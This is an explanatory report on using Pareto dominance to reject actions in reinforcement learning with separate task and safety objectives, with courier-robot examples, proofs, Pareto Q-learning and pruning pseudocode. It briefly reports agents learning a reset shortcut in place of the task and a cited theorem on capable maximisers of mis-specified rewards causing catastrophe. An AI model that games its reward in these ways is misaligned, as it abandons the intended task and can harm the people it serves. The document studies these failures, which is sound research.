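# Pareto dominance as a test for rejecting actions in reinforcement learning with task and safety objectives

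## Rewards as vectors and what dominance means

Pareto dominance is a relation between options that are scored on several scales. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, the options are actions and the scales are the designer's objectives, such as finishing a delivery and not breaking anything on the way. If an available action dominates the one the program is about to take, switching to it would do no worse on any objective and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't require knowing how much breakage a delivery is worth.

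### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, which is ordinarily a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions.

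The agent tries to maximise its return, meaning the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because outcomes are partly random, the agent uses expected returns. The value of an action x in a state s, written Q(s, x), is the expected return if the agent takes x in s and then follows its policy.

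*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives a traffic-light example. Ten cars wait on one road and four on the other, the reward at each step is minus the number of cars waiting, and γ is 0.9. A green light clears its road, and one new car arrives on each road per step. After the first step, the policy always serves the longer queue. Serving the longer queue first has a value of −43.7, compared with −49.1 for serving the shorter one first. The immediate reward is −14 either way, so the difference comes from later steps.

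### From one number to a vector

A multi-objective Markov decision process is the same, except that each reward is a vector, a list with one entry per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) requires at least two entries. Röpke's traffic light, for instance, gets one reward for short queues and another for the share of time the intersection is clear.

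Discounting and averaging work entry by entry, so each action ends up with a value vector:

**Q**(s, x) = (Q₁(s, x), Q₂(s, x), …, Qₙ(s, x))

where Qᵢ is the expected return on objective i. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, describe a learning scheme that stores such a vector for every pair of state and action and updates each entry from its own reward. The entries are averages, and they hide how widely outcomes vary around them.

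A task objective measures how well the agent does its job. A safety objective measures harm or side effects, and its scores are usually zero or negative, with zero meaning no harm. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert give the example of "make money" and "avoid negative impacts on my environment".

### The dominance relations

Take two value vectors **u** and **v** with n entries each. Then **u** dominates **v** when

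uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one objective j.

A value vector **u** strictly dominates **v** when uᵢ > vᵢ for every objective i. An action is non-dominated when no available alternative dominates it, and the value vectors of all the non-dominated actions form the Pareto front. The literature mostly states these definitions for whole policies, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) does. They also apply to single actions once we specify what the agent will do afterwards.

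Papers use different names for these relations. Van Moffaert and Nowé write "strictly dominate" for what this report calls dominance, while Röpke uses "strictly" only for an improvement on every objective. Chen and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Monte Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Objective Informative Planning*, add weak dominance, which requires only the first of the two conditions. Two identical vectors therefore weakly dominate each other, though neither dominates the other.

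With a single reward, any two actions in a given state can be compared by value, though they may tie. This is not guaranteed with vector rewards, because the value vector "only defines a partial order over policies" (*Objective-Behavior Alignment*, 2026). Two actions are incomparable when each is better than the other on some objective, and dominance then gives no reason to prefer either.

Dominance is still an order, though. If **u** dominates **v** and **v** dominates **w**, then **u** dominates **w**, so a chain of dominance can never loop back to its start. Any finite set of actions therefore has at least one non-dominated member, so an agent that rejects all dominated actions always has an action left to take. Each dominated action in the set is also dominated by some non-dominated one.

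Dominance tends to reject fewer actions as the number of objectives grows. If scores on different objectives were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two randomly drawn actions dominates the other would be 2/2ⁿ for n objectives, or one half with two objectives, a quarter with three, and about one in 500 with ten. Real objectives are rarely independent, but the same tendency holds, so dominance is most useful for rejecting actions when there are few objectives.

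### Four actions

A hypothetical courier robot can cross a room in four ways. It can (a) walk around the furniture, (b) take a path that is no quicker than (a) and knocks over a vase, (c) cut a corner, which saves time but scuffs the floor, or (d) creep along very slowly and touch nothing. The value vectors might look like this.

| Action | Task | Safety | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | none |
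| b | 10 | −4 | a, c |
| c | 12 | −1 | none |
| d | 7 | 0 | a |

Action a dominates b because the two tie on the task and a does less harm. It also dominates d because they tie on safety and a has a better task score. Neither case is strict dominance, since each involves a tie. Action c strictly dominates b, since 12 is more than 10 and −1 is more than −4. Actions a and c are incomparable because c is better by 2 on the task but worse by 1 on safety. The Pareto front is {a, c}, or {(10, 0), (12, −1)} as vectors.

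Action d is also incomparable with both b and c, but it is still off the front because one dominating alternative is enough to exclude it. Whether an action is on the front depends on which other actions are available. If something blocked the path around the furniture, so that a was no longer available, d would join c on the front, while b would stay off it.

An agent that looks only at the task column will rate actions a and b as equally good. If it chooses between them by coin toss, it will break the vase half the time and gain no extra task reward by doing so.

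### Utility functions, weights and priorities

An agent cannot choose between a and c from the vectors alone. It can use a utility function, which turns a vector of returns into one number expressing how good that vector is. When returns are random, one can apply the function before or after averaging, and the results may differ.

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, which multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the task has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of k, the scores are 10 for a, 10 − 4k for b, 12 − k for c and 7 for d. Action c has the highest score when k is below 2, and a has the highest score when k is above 2. No positive k gives b or d the highest score.

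Some non-dominated options never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. In Röpke's traffic light example, three settings have delay and safety scores of (−10, 9), (−8, 7) and (−9, 7.5). None dominates another. But the average of the first two is (−9, 8), which dominates the third, so with positive weights at least one of the first two always has a higher weighted sum than the third. Someone who wants a compromise between the extremes may well still prefer the third setting, and a weighted sum cannot represent that preference.

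A priority order instead compares actions on the top-priority objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If the task comes first, the robot takes c. If safety comes first, a and d tie at zero, and the robot takes a because its task score is better. Practical versions loosen the order by ignoring any amount above a set threshold (thresholded lexicographic ordering) or by accepting a small loss, called slack, on the higher-priority objective.

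### Why safety often gets its own objective

A designer could avoid vectors by subtracting a penalty for harm from the task reward. This common practice is a weighted sum, with the weights fixed before the agent starts learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid harm. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that in task reward, or if it has misjudged the values.

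The size of the penalty is also hard to get right. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera-like images, includes an agent that subtracts cost from reward. *HASARD* tested this agent with four penalty scales between 0.1 and 2.0 and got widely different mixtures of reward and harm. On two of the benchmark's levels, though, the agent earned the highest reward of all the methods that stayed within the safety limit. So a penalty can work well, but finding the right scale takes trial and error.

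Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the best permitted solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2, where the task loss is cos x, the harm is sin x, and the harm must not exceed a limit between 0 and 1. The best permitted solution lies exactly at the limit, but the penalised loss, cos x + c sin x, is lowest at one end of the range for any coefficient c. The minimum is at x = π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at x = 0 when c is above 1, which causes no harm but has the worst possible task loss. They also object that lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning when it relaxes a safety requirement.

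Ramirez and colleagues propose a hard constraint, which differs somewhat from a safety objective. An agent has to meet a constraint but gains nothing by exceeding it, whereas under a safety objective less harm always counts in favour of an action. They accept that penalties or multi-objective methods may suit a quantity that is one objective among several. Hard constraints and safety objectives both measure harm separately, as does Safe RLHF, a method for training language models from human judgements. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one model learns to score helpfulness, a second learns to score harmfulness, and training keeps the average harm score under a limit.

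Testing for dominance requires keeping the rewards separate. With k set to 1, the four actions in the table score 10, 6, 11 and 7. The scores for b and d are close, although b broke a vase and d was only slow. People could reasonably dispute the trade-off between a and c, whereas choosing between a and b involves no trade-off, but the scores show both gaps only as a difference between two numbers. Hayes and colleagues make a related complaint about explanations. If asked why it did not swerve to save a vase, a robot with a single reward would answer that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could give a reason that a person can argue with, such as that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.

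*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should look for a better single reward instead of adding a separate cost signal, which would also have to be specified and would call for a new learning objective. It derives a penalty that provably leads the agent to minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states. This removes the need to guess the size of the penalty, at least where "unsafe" means a known set of states and avoiding them takes priority. It helps less where harm comes in degrees and people disagree about how much is acceptable. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report a broader objection from Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, who told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They disagree, and found on some side-effect problems that tuning a single-reward agent to behave safely took much more time and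 effort than tuning a multi-objective one. They concede that learning with vectors generally takes more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

### Ruling out and choosing

Much of the multi-objective literature splits a decision into two steps. The first removes options that would be wrong under any acceptable trade-off, and the second picks from what remains. Roijers and colleagues point out that decision analysts normally show people the alternatives before asking for preferences, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing among actual options. Chen and Liu use the same two steps in a planner for robots that collect environmental samples. It first estimates which moves are non-dominated, then picks one at random unless the user has a preference, such as gathering information early and concentrating on the most interesting spots later.

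We can rule out b and d if we know the value vectors and agree that a higher score on either objective is an improvement. To choose between a and c, we also have to decide whether two more units of task value are worth one unit of harm.

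## The argument against preferring a dominated action, and what it assumes

If each action has one certain outcome, its value vector is exactly what the agent will get. In that case, the argument against taking a dominated action makes only one assumption about preferences: a higher score on any objective is an improvement if the other scores stay the same.

### The proof

A utility function f is strictly monotone when it rises every time at least one entry rises and no entry falls. Suppose **u** dominates **v**. Start from **v** and raise, one at a time, each entry on which **u** is higher. There is at least one such entry, and every step increases f, so by the time we reach **u** we have

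f(**u**) > f(**v**).

The proof doesn't use the shape of f, so the result holds however someone trades one objective against another. In the courier example, a (10, 0) scores 4 higher on safety than b (10, −4). A person who loves vases and a person who barely notices them will disagree about how much better a is, but both must rank it above b. With a weighted sum, the gap is 4k, which is positive for every positive k. A strict priority order also ranks the dominating action higher, because it decides by the first objective on which the two actions differ, and the dominating action scores higher on that objective.

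Dominance also doesn't depend on the units of each objective. If the designer scores a broken vase as −400 instead of −4, a still dominates b, whereas a weighted sum would need a new k. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* lists putting objectives on a common scale as a key unsolved problem. Dominance avoids this problem because it compares actions on one objective at a time.

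Some of the literature takes it as an axiom that the Pareto front is the right set of solutions. Roijers and colleagues instead start from what is known about the user's utility function, and they derive the Pareto front when they know only that the function is monotone. Without monotonicity or another assumption in its place, they can't rule out any policy.

If **u** and **v** differ, monotonicity alone rules out preferring **v** to **u** only when **u** dominates **v**. Suppose **u** does not dominate **v**. Then **v** must be higher on some objective i. Give that objective a weight of W and every other objective a weight of 1. The weighted sum for **v** exceeds the sum for **u** by W(vᵢ − uᵢ) plus a fixed amount from the other objectives. This difference is positive once W is large enough, so at least one strictly monotone function gives **v** a higher value. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent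 Decision Making* (2019) likewise says of policies that if we know only that the utility function is monotone, we can in general infer preferences only from dominance.

A weakly monotone function never falls when an objective rises, but it may stay level. The same steps then give only f(**u**) ≥ f(**v**), so a dominated action can tie with the action that dominates it but never beat it. Roijers and colleagues give the extreme example of a function that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies tie. More ordinary examples are a function that gives safety no weight and one that stops counting an objective above a threshold. An agent with finitely many actions can still discard every dominated one without lowering its best achievable utility, because some non-dominated action is always at least as good.

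### Why passing the test is no recommendation

Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. The first has only one mineral, the second has only another, and the third has some of both but less overall. Suppose the yields in tonnes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of these dominates another. But the first two average (5, 5), which is more of both minerals than the third site yields, so one of them earns more than the third whatever the prices. An owner who only wants money should never choose the third site, although it passes the dominance test.

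The owner in the example prefers the third site because it keeps clients for both minerals at least partly happy. A strictly monotone function, the Tchebycheff function, can represent this preference. It penalises each option mainly for its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (10, 10), and adds a very small penalty for the sum of the shortfalls. With weights of one half, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for the third site and 5 for each of the others, so the third site wins. According to Roijers and colleagues, suitable weights in this function can make any option on the Pareto front the best one. If we know that the utility function is a weighted sum, we can reject more than the dominated options, as Hayes and colleagues explain, but knowing only that it is monotone doesn't allow this.

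Passing the test therefore means that some monotone preference would favour the action, though perhaps one that nobody holds. Suppose the courier robot had a fifth route that scored (13, −500) because it was slightly faster than c but wrecked the room. This route would be non-dominated because no other route is as fast, but it would have the highest weighted sum only if k were below about 0.002.

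### Dominance over states and over opponents' moves

In decision theory and game theory, "dominance" compares actions across possible states of the world or an opponent's possible moves, only one of which will occur. Pareto dominance instead compares actions across objectives, and the robot gets both its task score and its safety score.

This difference avoids a familiar mistake. Comparing actions state by state is a sound way to show dominance only if the states are independent of the choice. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying is more fun in either column, so it seems to dominate, but studying affects whether the student passes. A value vector avoids this problem if the agent has calculated it correctly, because each score already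 includes the effects of the action.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, is a harder case. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put the million in only if it expected you to take the opaque box alone. Taking both is $1,000 better whether or not the million is there, and your choice can no longer affect whether it is. *Timeless Decision Theory* makes this lack of influence an explicit condition of the dominance principle. Yet people who take one box usually leave much richer. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the principle is false, though they defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

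Money is the only objective in Newcomb's problem, so Pareto dominance reduces to preferring more money, which both one-boxers and two-boxers accept. They disagree about how to calculate the value of each choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we use the probability of the million given the choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If we count only what the choice can cause, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The Pareto test takes the value vectors as given, so it doesn't settle which calculation to use whenever an outcome depends on someone's prediction of what the agent will do.

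In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two isolated players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If both players follow dominance over moves, they get (1, 1), which (3, 3) strictly dominates when the two payoffs are treated as two objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* finds the same split as in Newcomb's problem, with conditional probabilities favouring cooperation and causal ones favouring defection. An agent that had both payoffs as its own objectives would have no dominance argument for defecting. Against a cooperating partner, for instance, it would choose between (3, 3) and (5, 0), which are incomparable. But a group of agents that each apply the test to their own objectives can still reach an outcome that is worse for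 all of them.

### When the list of objectives is incomplete

An action that is dominated on the listed objectives may be the best one on an objective nobody listed. Suppose a baby is asleep in the room the courier robot has to cross. Walking around the furniture (a) wakes the baby, but creeping (d) doesn't. On the two listed objectives, a scores (10, 0) and d scores (7, 0), so a dominates d. If quiet is added as a third objective, the vectors become (10, 0, −3) and (7, 0, 0), and neither action dominates the other.

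Adding an objective can remove a dominance relation between two actions, but it can create one only if the actions tied on every existing objective. Apart from such ties, a list of objectives that is too short makes the test reject too many actions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study incomplete lists in a model with limited resources. The user cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. They derive the exact conditions under which optimising this reward indefinitely drives the user's overall utility arbitrarily low. Their agent maximises a single reward, which is more drastic than comparing two actions. But the baby example has some of the same problem, since action *a* gets its better task score by making more noise.

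The best reply is that an agent that doesn't measure noise has no good way to find d. Any other rule based on the same two scores would pick d only by accident, so dropping the test wouldn't help the baby. The reply is weaker if the agent has another reason to consider d, for instance if it has watched a person creep across the room every afternoon. That habit may carry information that the scores lack, and it would then be sensible for the agent to ask before switching to the dominating action.

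A designer can also lengthen the list of objectives. *A brief review* argues that, as long as the list includes all the fundamental objectives, each one works as a safety objective against the others. The paper concedes that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, which may make the agent harder to predict. A longer list also makes dominance rarer, so the test wrongly rejects fewer actions but also rejects fewer actions overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer another remedy, letting the user update the objective over time.

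### When more is not better

Suppose a heating controller scores its settings on room temperature and on energy saved, and the residents want 21 °C. Two settings use the same energy, but one gives 21 °C and the other gives 30 °C. The 30 °C setting dominates on the raw scores, so the test rejects the 21 °C setting.

Roijers and colleagues write that it is difficult to think of a utility function that isn't strictly monotone unless one has a very unnatural notion of reward. That is fair if the scores are rewards, which designers normally build so that more is better, but a score can also be a plain measurement, such as temperature. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that most or even all biological needs have a set point, and that going past it harms the objective the agent was pursuing. This is a stronger claim than diminishing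 returns, where extra units help less and less but never hurt. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, also introduces test environments with such objectives, which AI safety benchmarks have largely neglected.

The usual fix is to score temperature by its distance from the set point. If the score is minus the squared distance, the two settings get 0 and −81 on temperature, so the 21 °C setting now dominates. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) uses this kind of reward for set-point tracking and a separate one for economic objectives, where more is better.

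The repair works even if residents disagree about the set point. If one wants 19 °C and another wants 23 °C, the distance from each resident's preferred temperature can be a separate objective. Every temperature from 19 to 23 °C is then non-dominated, and any colder or hotter temperature is dominated.

One has to measure the distance from the target before averaging over time, though, because a room that spends half the day at 11 °C and half at 31 °C averages exactly the target of 21 °C. Pihlakas also warns of the opposite mistake. An agent that tried to keep hunger and thirst balanced at every moment would spend its time running between food and water and get too little of both.

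Set points also fit the ordinary aim of maximising a return. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) measures an agent's discomfort by a "drive", which grows with the distance from the set point, and rewards the agent at the rate at which the drive falls. Integration by parts then gives

return = starting drive − |ln γ| × (discounted total of future drive).

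The agent can't change the starting drive, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the least discounted discomfort.

A correct score still doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to behave well. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agents earned a reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. No policy could earn more than 0.75 from relief in an episode. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs to zero, they learned it in only 2 of 80.

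On every layout that Metoyer sampled, at least one route to the goal earned a higher total reward than giving up, which could earn at most 0.75. The learning method failed to find those routes, and a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action restored task performance in every run. So scoring the distance from a set point ranks the options correctly, but an agent can still learn to take a worse one.

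### When the menu is wrong

If the set of actions being compared leaves out a feasible one, the test may fail to reject a dominated action. A courier robot that doesn't consider walking around the furniture will have no reason to reject creeping. The robot loses some time, but the test hasn't wrongly rejected any action.

Listing an infeasible action is worse. Suppose someone has parked a trolley on the path around the furniture, but a is still listed. The test rejects d because a dominates it. Then the robot finds that a is blocked, and the only action left is c, which scuffs the floor, whereas creeping (d) would have done no harm. The designer should therefore remove infeasible and forbidden actions before running the test, and run it again if a later check removes an action that had dominated others.

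A designer also has to decide whether to count mixtures of actions as available options. If the mine owner can split the season equally between the first two sites, the yield might be (5, 5), which dominates the third site's (4, 4). If the owner must commit to one site, choosing between the first two by coin toss gives the same yield on average, but one group of clients ends up with nothing. Roijers and colleagues add that choosing at random can be unethical, for example when the policy decides a patient's treatment.

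Generating more candidate actions also takes time. If searching for a better route delays the delivery, that delay should lower the task scores of the actions the search finds.

### Agents that aim for a range

Some researchers reject the idea that an agent should always take the better-scoring action. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that tries to reach a target region, called an aspiration set. Their example is a shopper who must buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. An €8 trip and a €9.50 trip for the same fruit both meet the aspiration, so the agent may take either. For someone who wants to save money, the cheaper trip dominates.

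The agent uses a model of its environment to compute, for each state and action, a region of average totals that it can still reach. At each step, it picks one candidate action freely and others that move the average in different directions. For each candidate, it shifts and shrinks the target to fit what that action can achieve. It then chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average inside the target and make the freely picked candidate as likely as possible. Once it sees the next state, it repeats the procedure with the new target. Dima and colleagues prove that this meets the aspiration on average if the initial target overlaps the region the agent computed.

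Many actions are adequate, so the agent can choose among them for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether on purpose or through an internal failure. They also suggest staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. They advise against optimizing even these criteria as far as possible, and would have the agent choose partly at random, with safer-looking actions more likely. This is because harmful plans that happen to score well tend to be unusual, so a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to pick one.

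Suppose the courier robot's target is a task score between 6 and 11 and a safety score between −0.5 and 0. Both a and d meet this target, so the agent may deliberately creep even though walking dominates creeping.

The dissent matters because the dominance test is a form of maximising. With a single objective, "dominates" means "scores higher", so an agent that rejects every dominated action keeps only the highest-scoring ones. With several objectives, more actions survive, but they all lie on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can be improved without worsening another. If the scores are slightly wrong, actions that exploit the error are most likely to be among the survivors.

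Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalise this worry. In their model, a capable agent maximises a fixed reward, based on outcomes, that only approximates what its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller would probably just fall over, while one with a superintelligent controller rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary reward. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes in the model. The theorem is about maximising one reward, so it applies most directly to the test with a single objective. It is less relevant to a choice among four ways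 to cross a room, which leaves little scope for an extreme plan.

A defender of the test can answer that the conflict is partly verbal. Dima and colleagues say that their metrics are not quantities to maximise, so the assumption that more is better doesn't hold for those metrics. If the only objective is to land in the target region, a and d tie, and the agent breaks no rule by creeping. If creeping has some further advantage, such as keeping the future predictable, the designer can add that advantage to the list of objectives, and d will no longer be dominated. Dima and colleagues would probably object to this addition, since predictability would then become one more score for the agent to maximise.

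The defender has a stronger argument about harm. If the designer widens the safety range to run from −5 to 0, b qualifies along with a and d. An agent that chooses among the three with equal probability will break the vase a third of the time and gain nothing by it. A narrower range would prevent this, but the designer would have to know in advance how little harm the task requires. With the dominance test, the agent can work that out from the available actions. Random choice also relies on most adequate actions being harmless, which would not be true in a room crowded with vases.

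A compromise is to reject an action only if some alternative does less harm and has the same task score. This removes b and keeps d, so the agent never picks the more harmful of two actions with equal task scores, but it can still turn down a higher score. The rule would fit into Dima and colleagues' method, which lets the designer choose how the agent picks its candidates.

Operations researchers have met the same problem in goal programming, a planning method that tries to get as close as possible to target levels set by the user. Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency*, trace the method to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. A plan that hits all its targets may still be dominated, and their chapter is about finding and improving such plans. Doing so makes sense for a factory whose costs and output are easy to measure,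 but it is riskier with a very capable agent and a rough measure of harm, because the agent may have found an action that scores better on everything only because the measure is faulty.

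## Testing dominance when an action is the first of many

Each of the courier robot's four actions had only one value vector because each action finished the job. Usually an action only begins a job, and the result depends on what the agent does next. With a single reward, one number per action is still enough, because the agent can assume it will follow up with the best continuation, and any two best continuations have the same value. With vector rewards, an action may have several incomparable continuations, each best under some preference, and the agent has to keep a vector for each.

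### A hall with two doors

Suppose the robot starts in a hall with two doors. If it goes left, it scrapes the door frame, for a reward of (0, −1), and enters a corridor with only one way forward, which earns (10, 0). If it goes right, it hands over a letter, for (2, 0), and enters a room that it can cross by hurrying (10, −6), walking (7, −2) or creeping (4, 0). With γ set to 1, going left totals (10, −1), while going right totals (12, −6) if the robot hurries, (9, −2) if it walks and (6, 0) if it creeps.

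| Door | Then | Total | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | corridor | (10, −1) | none |
| right | hurry | (12, −6) | none |
| right | walk | (9, −2) | left |
| right | creep | (6, 0) | none |

Suppose the robot stores one vector per door and currently walks whenever it is in the room. The right door's vector is then (9, −2). Since (10, −1) strictly dominates this vector, the robot discards the right door. It then loses both the fastest route and the only harmless one, although neither is dominated.

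Another way of filling in the single vector causes the opposite mistake. If the robot learns each objective separately and assumes the best continuation for each, the right door gets (12, 0), where 12 is the task score from hurrying and 0 is the safety score from creeping. This vector strictly dominates the left door, but no route earns both scores. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that when moves have random results, learners that keep one vector per action can settle on a dominated policy.

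### The correct test

Let V(s) be the set of non-dominated vectors that the agent can obtain from state s. If action x earns the reward vector **r** and leads to state s′ with certainty, then

Qset(s, x) = { **r** + γ**v** : **v** in V(s′) }

V(s) = prune(the vectors in Qset(s, x), for all actions x)

where "prune" removes every vector that another one in the collection dominates. Pruning the continuations early loses nothing. If **v** dominates **w**, then **r** + γ**v** dominates **r** + γ**w**, because multiplying both by a positive γ and adding the same **r** leaves every comparison as it was.

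The agent can discard x only if every vector in Qset(s, x) is dominated by a vector from some other action. The robot keeps the right door because no other vector dominates (12, −6) or (6, 0). The dominating vectors needn't all come from the same action. Suppose a third door offered (9, −1) and (5, 0). The left door's (10, −1) would dominate (9, −1), and the right door's (6, 0) would dominate (5, 0). The robot could then discard the third door, even though neither of the other doors alone dominates both of its vectors.

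Equal vectors don't dominate each other, so a dominance test alone leaves ties in place. Roijers and colleagues define a smaller set, the Pareto coverage set, that keeps only one policy from each group with identical values. Similarly, an agent can discard an action if other actions' vectors dominate or equal each of its own. It has to remove such actions one at a time, or two tied actions could eliminate each other.

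In the common case where two actions lead to the same state, they have the same continuations, so the agent can compare their immediate rewards without using sets. For example, if a robot breaks a vase on the way to a room it could have reached just as quickly without breaking anything, it has taken a dominated action, whatever it does afterwards. The agent needs the sets when the harmful action leads to a different state, for instance if breaking the vase opens a shortcut.

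The best continuation can also depend on what the agent has already earned. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the user cares only about the smaller of two totals, and the agent can finish with either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which makes both totals 7. If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes both totals 5, because (4, 4) would leave the smaller one at 4. An agent that chose one continuation in advance would get one of these cases wrong.

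Set-valued equations also work for problems that never end. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the set of all values that policies can attain when random choices are allowed. The ordinary single-reward equation has exactly one solution, but the set-valued equation has several, including the empty set, and the correct one is the largest.

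### Pareto Q-learning

To use these equations, the agent must know where each action leads. Van Moffaert and Nowé's method, Pareto Q-learning, learns the sets by trial and error. It builds on D. J. White's 1982 algorithm for known environments and on Q-learning, which moves a stored value a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Moving stored values in this way is difficult when each action has a set of them. If the right door has two stored vectors and the room now has three, it isn't clear which of the two should move towards which of the three. A program could label the matching vectors, but the labels stop matching when the agent discovers a new continuation, or when better estimates show that an old vector is dominated.

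Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the matching problem by storing immediate rewards separately from future returns. For each state and action, the program keeps the average immediate reward vector, R(s, x), and the set of non-dominated vectors available from the next state, ND(s, x). It computes the action's full set only when needed, by adding R(s, x) to each discounted vector in ND(s, x).

1. Choose an action x in state s.
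2. Take it, and observe the reward vector **r** and the next state s′.
3. Merge the sets of all actions in s′, prune the result, and store it as ND(s, x) in place of the old set.
4. Add (**r** − R(s, x))/n to R(s, x), where n counts how often the agent has taken x in s.
5. Carry on from s′ until the episode ends.

When the robot first goes through the right door, it has not yet tried any action in the room, so the door's set is just {(2, 0)}. If it then creeps, it stores (4, 0) for creeping, and the next time it goes through the door, the door's set becomes {(6, 0)}. Once it has also tried walking and hurrying and then gone through the door again, the set is {(12, −6), (9, −2), (6, 0)}. Merging this with the left door's set and pruning removes (9, −2).

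If the robot had walked on its first visit instead, the right door's set would at first have been {(9, −2)}, which the left door dominates. If the robot had then discarded the right door for good, it would never have found out about creeping. A learning agent therefore has to keep trying actions that currently fail the test. Van Moffaert and Nowé's agent takes a random action with a probability that shrinks as it learns.

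If an action can lead to several states, the program keeps a separate average reward and future set for each one and combines them using the observed frequency of each state. Van Moffaert and Nowé don't formally prove that the method converges, but they argue that it should, because White's repeated pruning does. They also restrict the method to tasks that end.

### How to prune

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, reproduce a simple pruning procedure.

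```
prune(V):
    front = empty set
    while V is not empty:
        best = first vector in V
        for each v in V:
            if v dominates best:
                best = v
        remove best from V
        remove every vector that best dominates from V
        add best to front
    return front
```

With the hall's vectors in the order (9, −2), (12, −6), (10, −1), (6, 0), the first pass starts with (9, −2), skips (12, −6), switches to (10, −1), and skips (6, 0). It then moves (10, −1) to the front and deletes (9, −2). Two more passes add (12, −6) and (6, 0).

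A single pass is enough to find a non-dominated vector because dominance is transitive. Suppose some vector **v** dominated the final choice. The final choice equals or dominates the program's choice when it reached **v**, so **v** would have dominated that earlier choice too. The program would then have switched to **v** and could not have ended with a vector that **v** dominates. Each pass adds one vector to the front, so the running time grows roughly with the number of vectors times the number on the front.

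### Choosing an action and keeping to a plan

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three ways of choosing actions during learning. The first is to choose at random among the actions that still have a vector after merging and pruning. The second is to choose the action with the most surviving vectors, which in the hall is the right door, by two to one. The third is to choose the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more objectives) of the region that the set dominates, bounded below by a reference point.

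The choice of reference point can decide which door has the larger hypervolume, even when the vectors stay the same. Measured from (0, −10), the right door has a hypervolume of 96 and the left door 90. Measured from (0, −6), the right door has 48 and the left door 50. Van Moffaert and Nowé advise choosing the point pessimistically and with great care.

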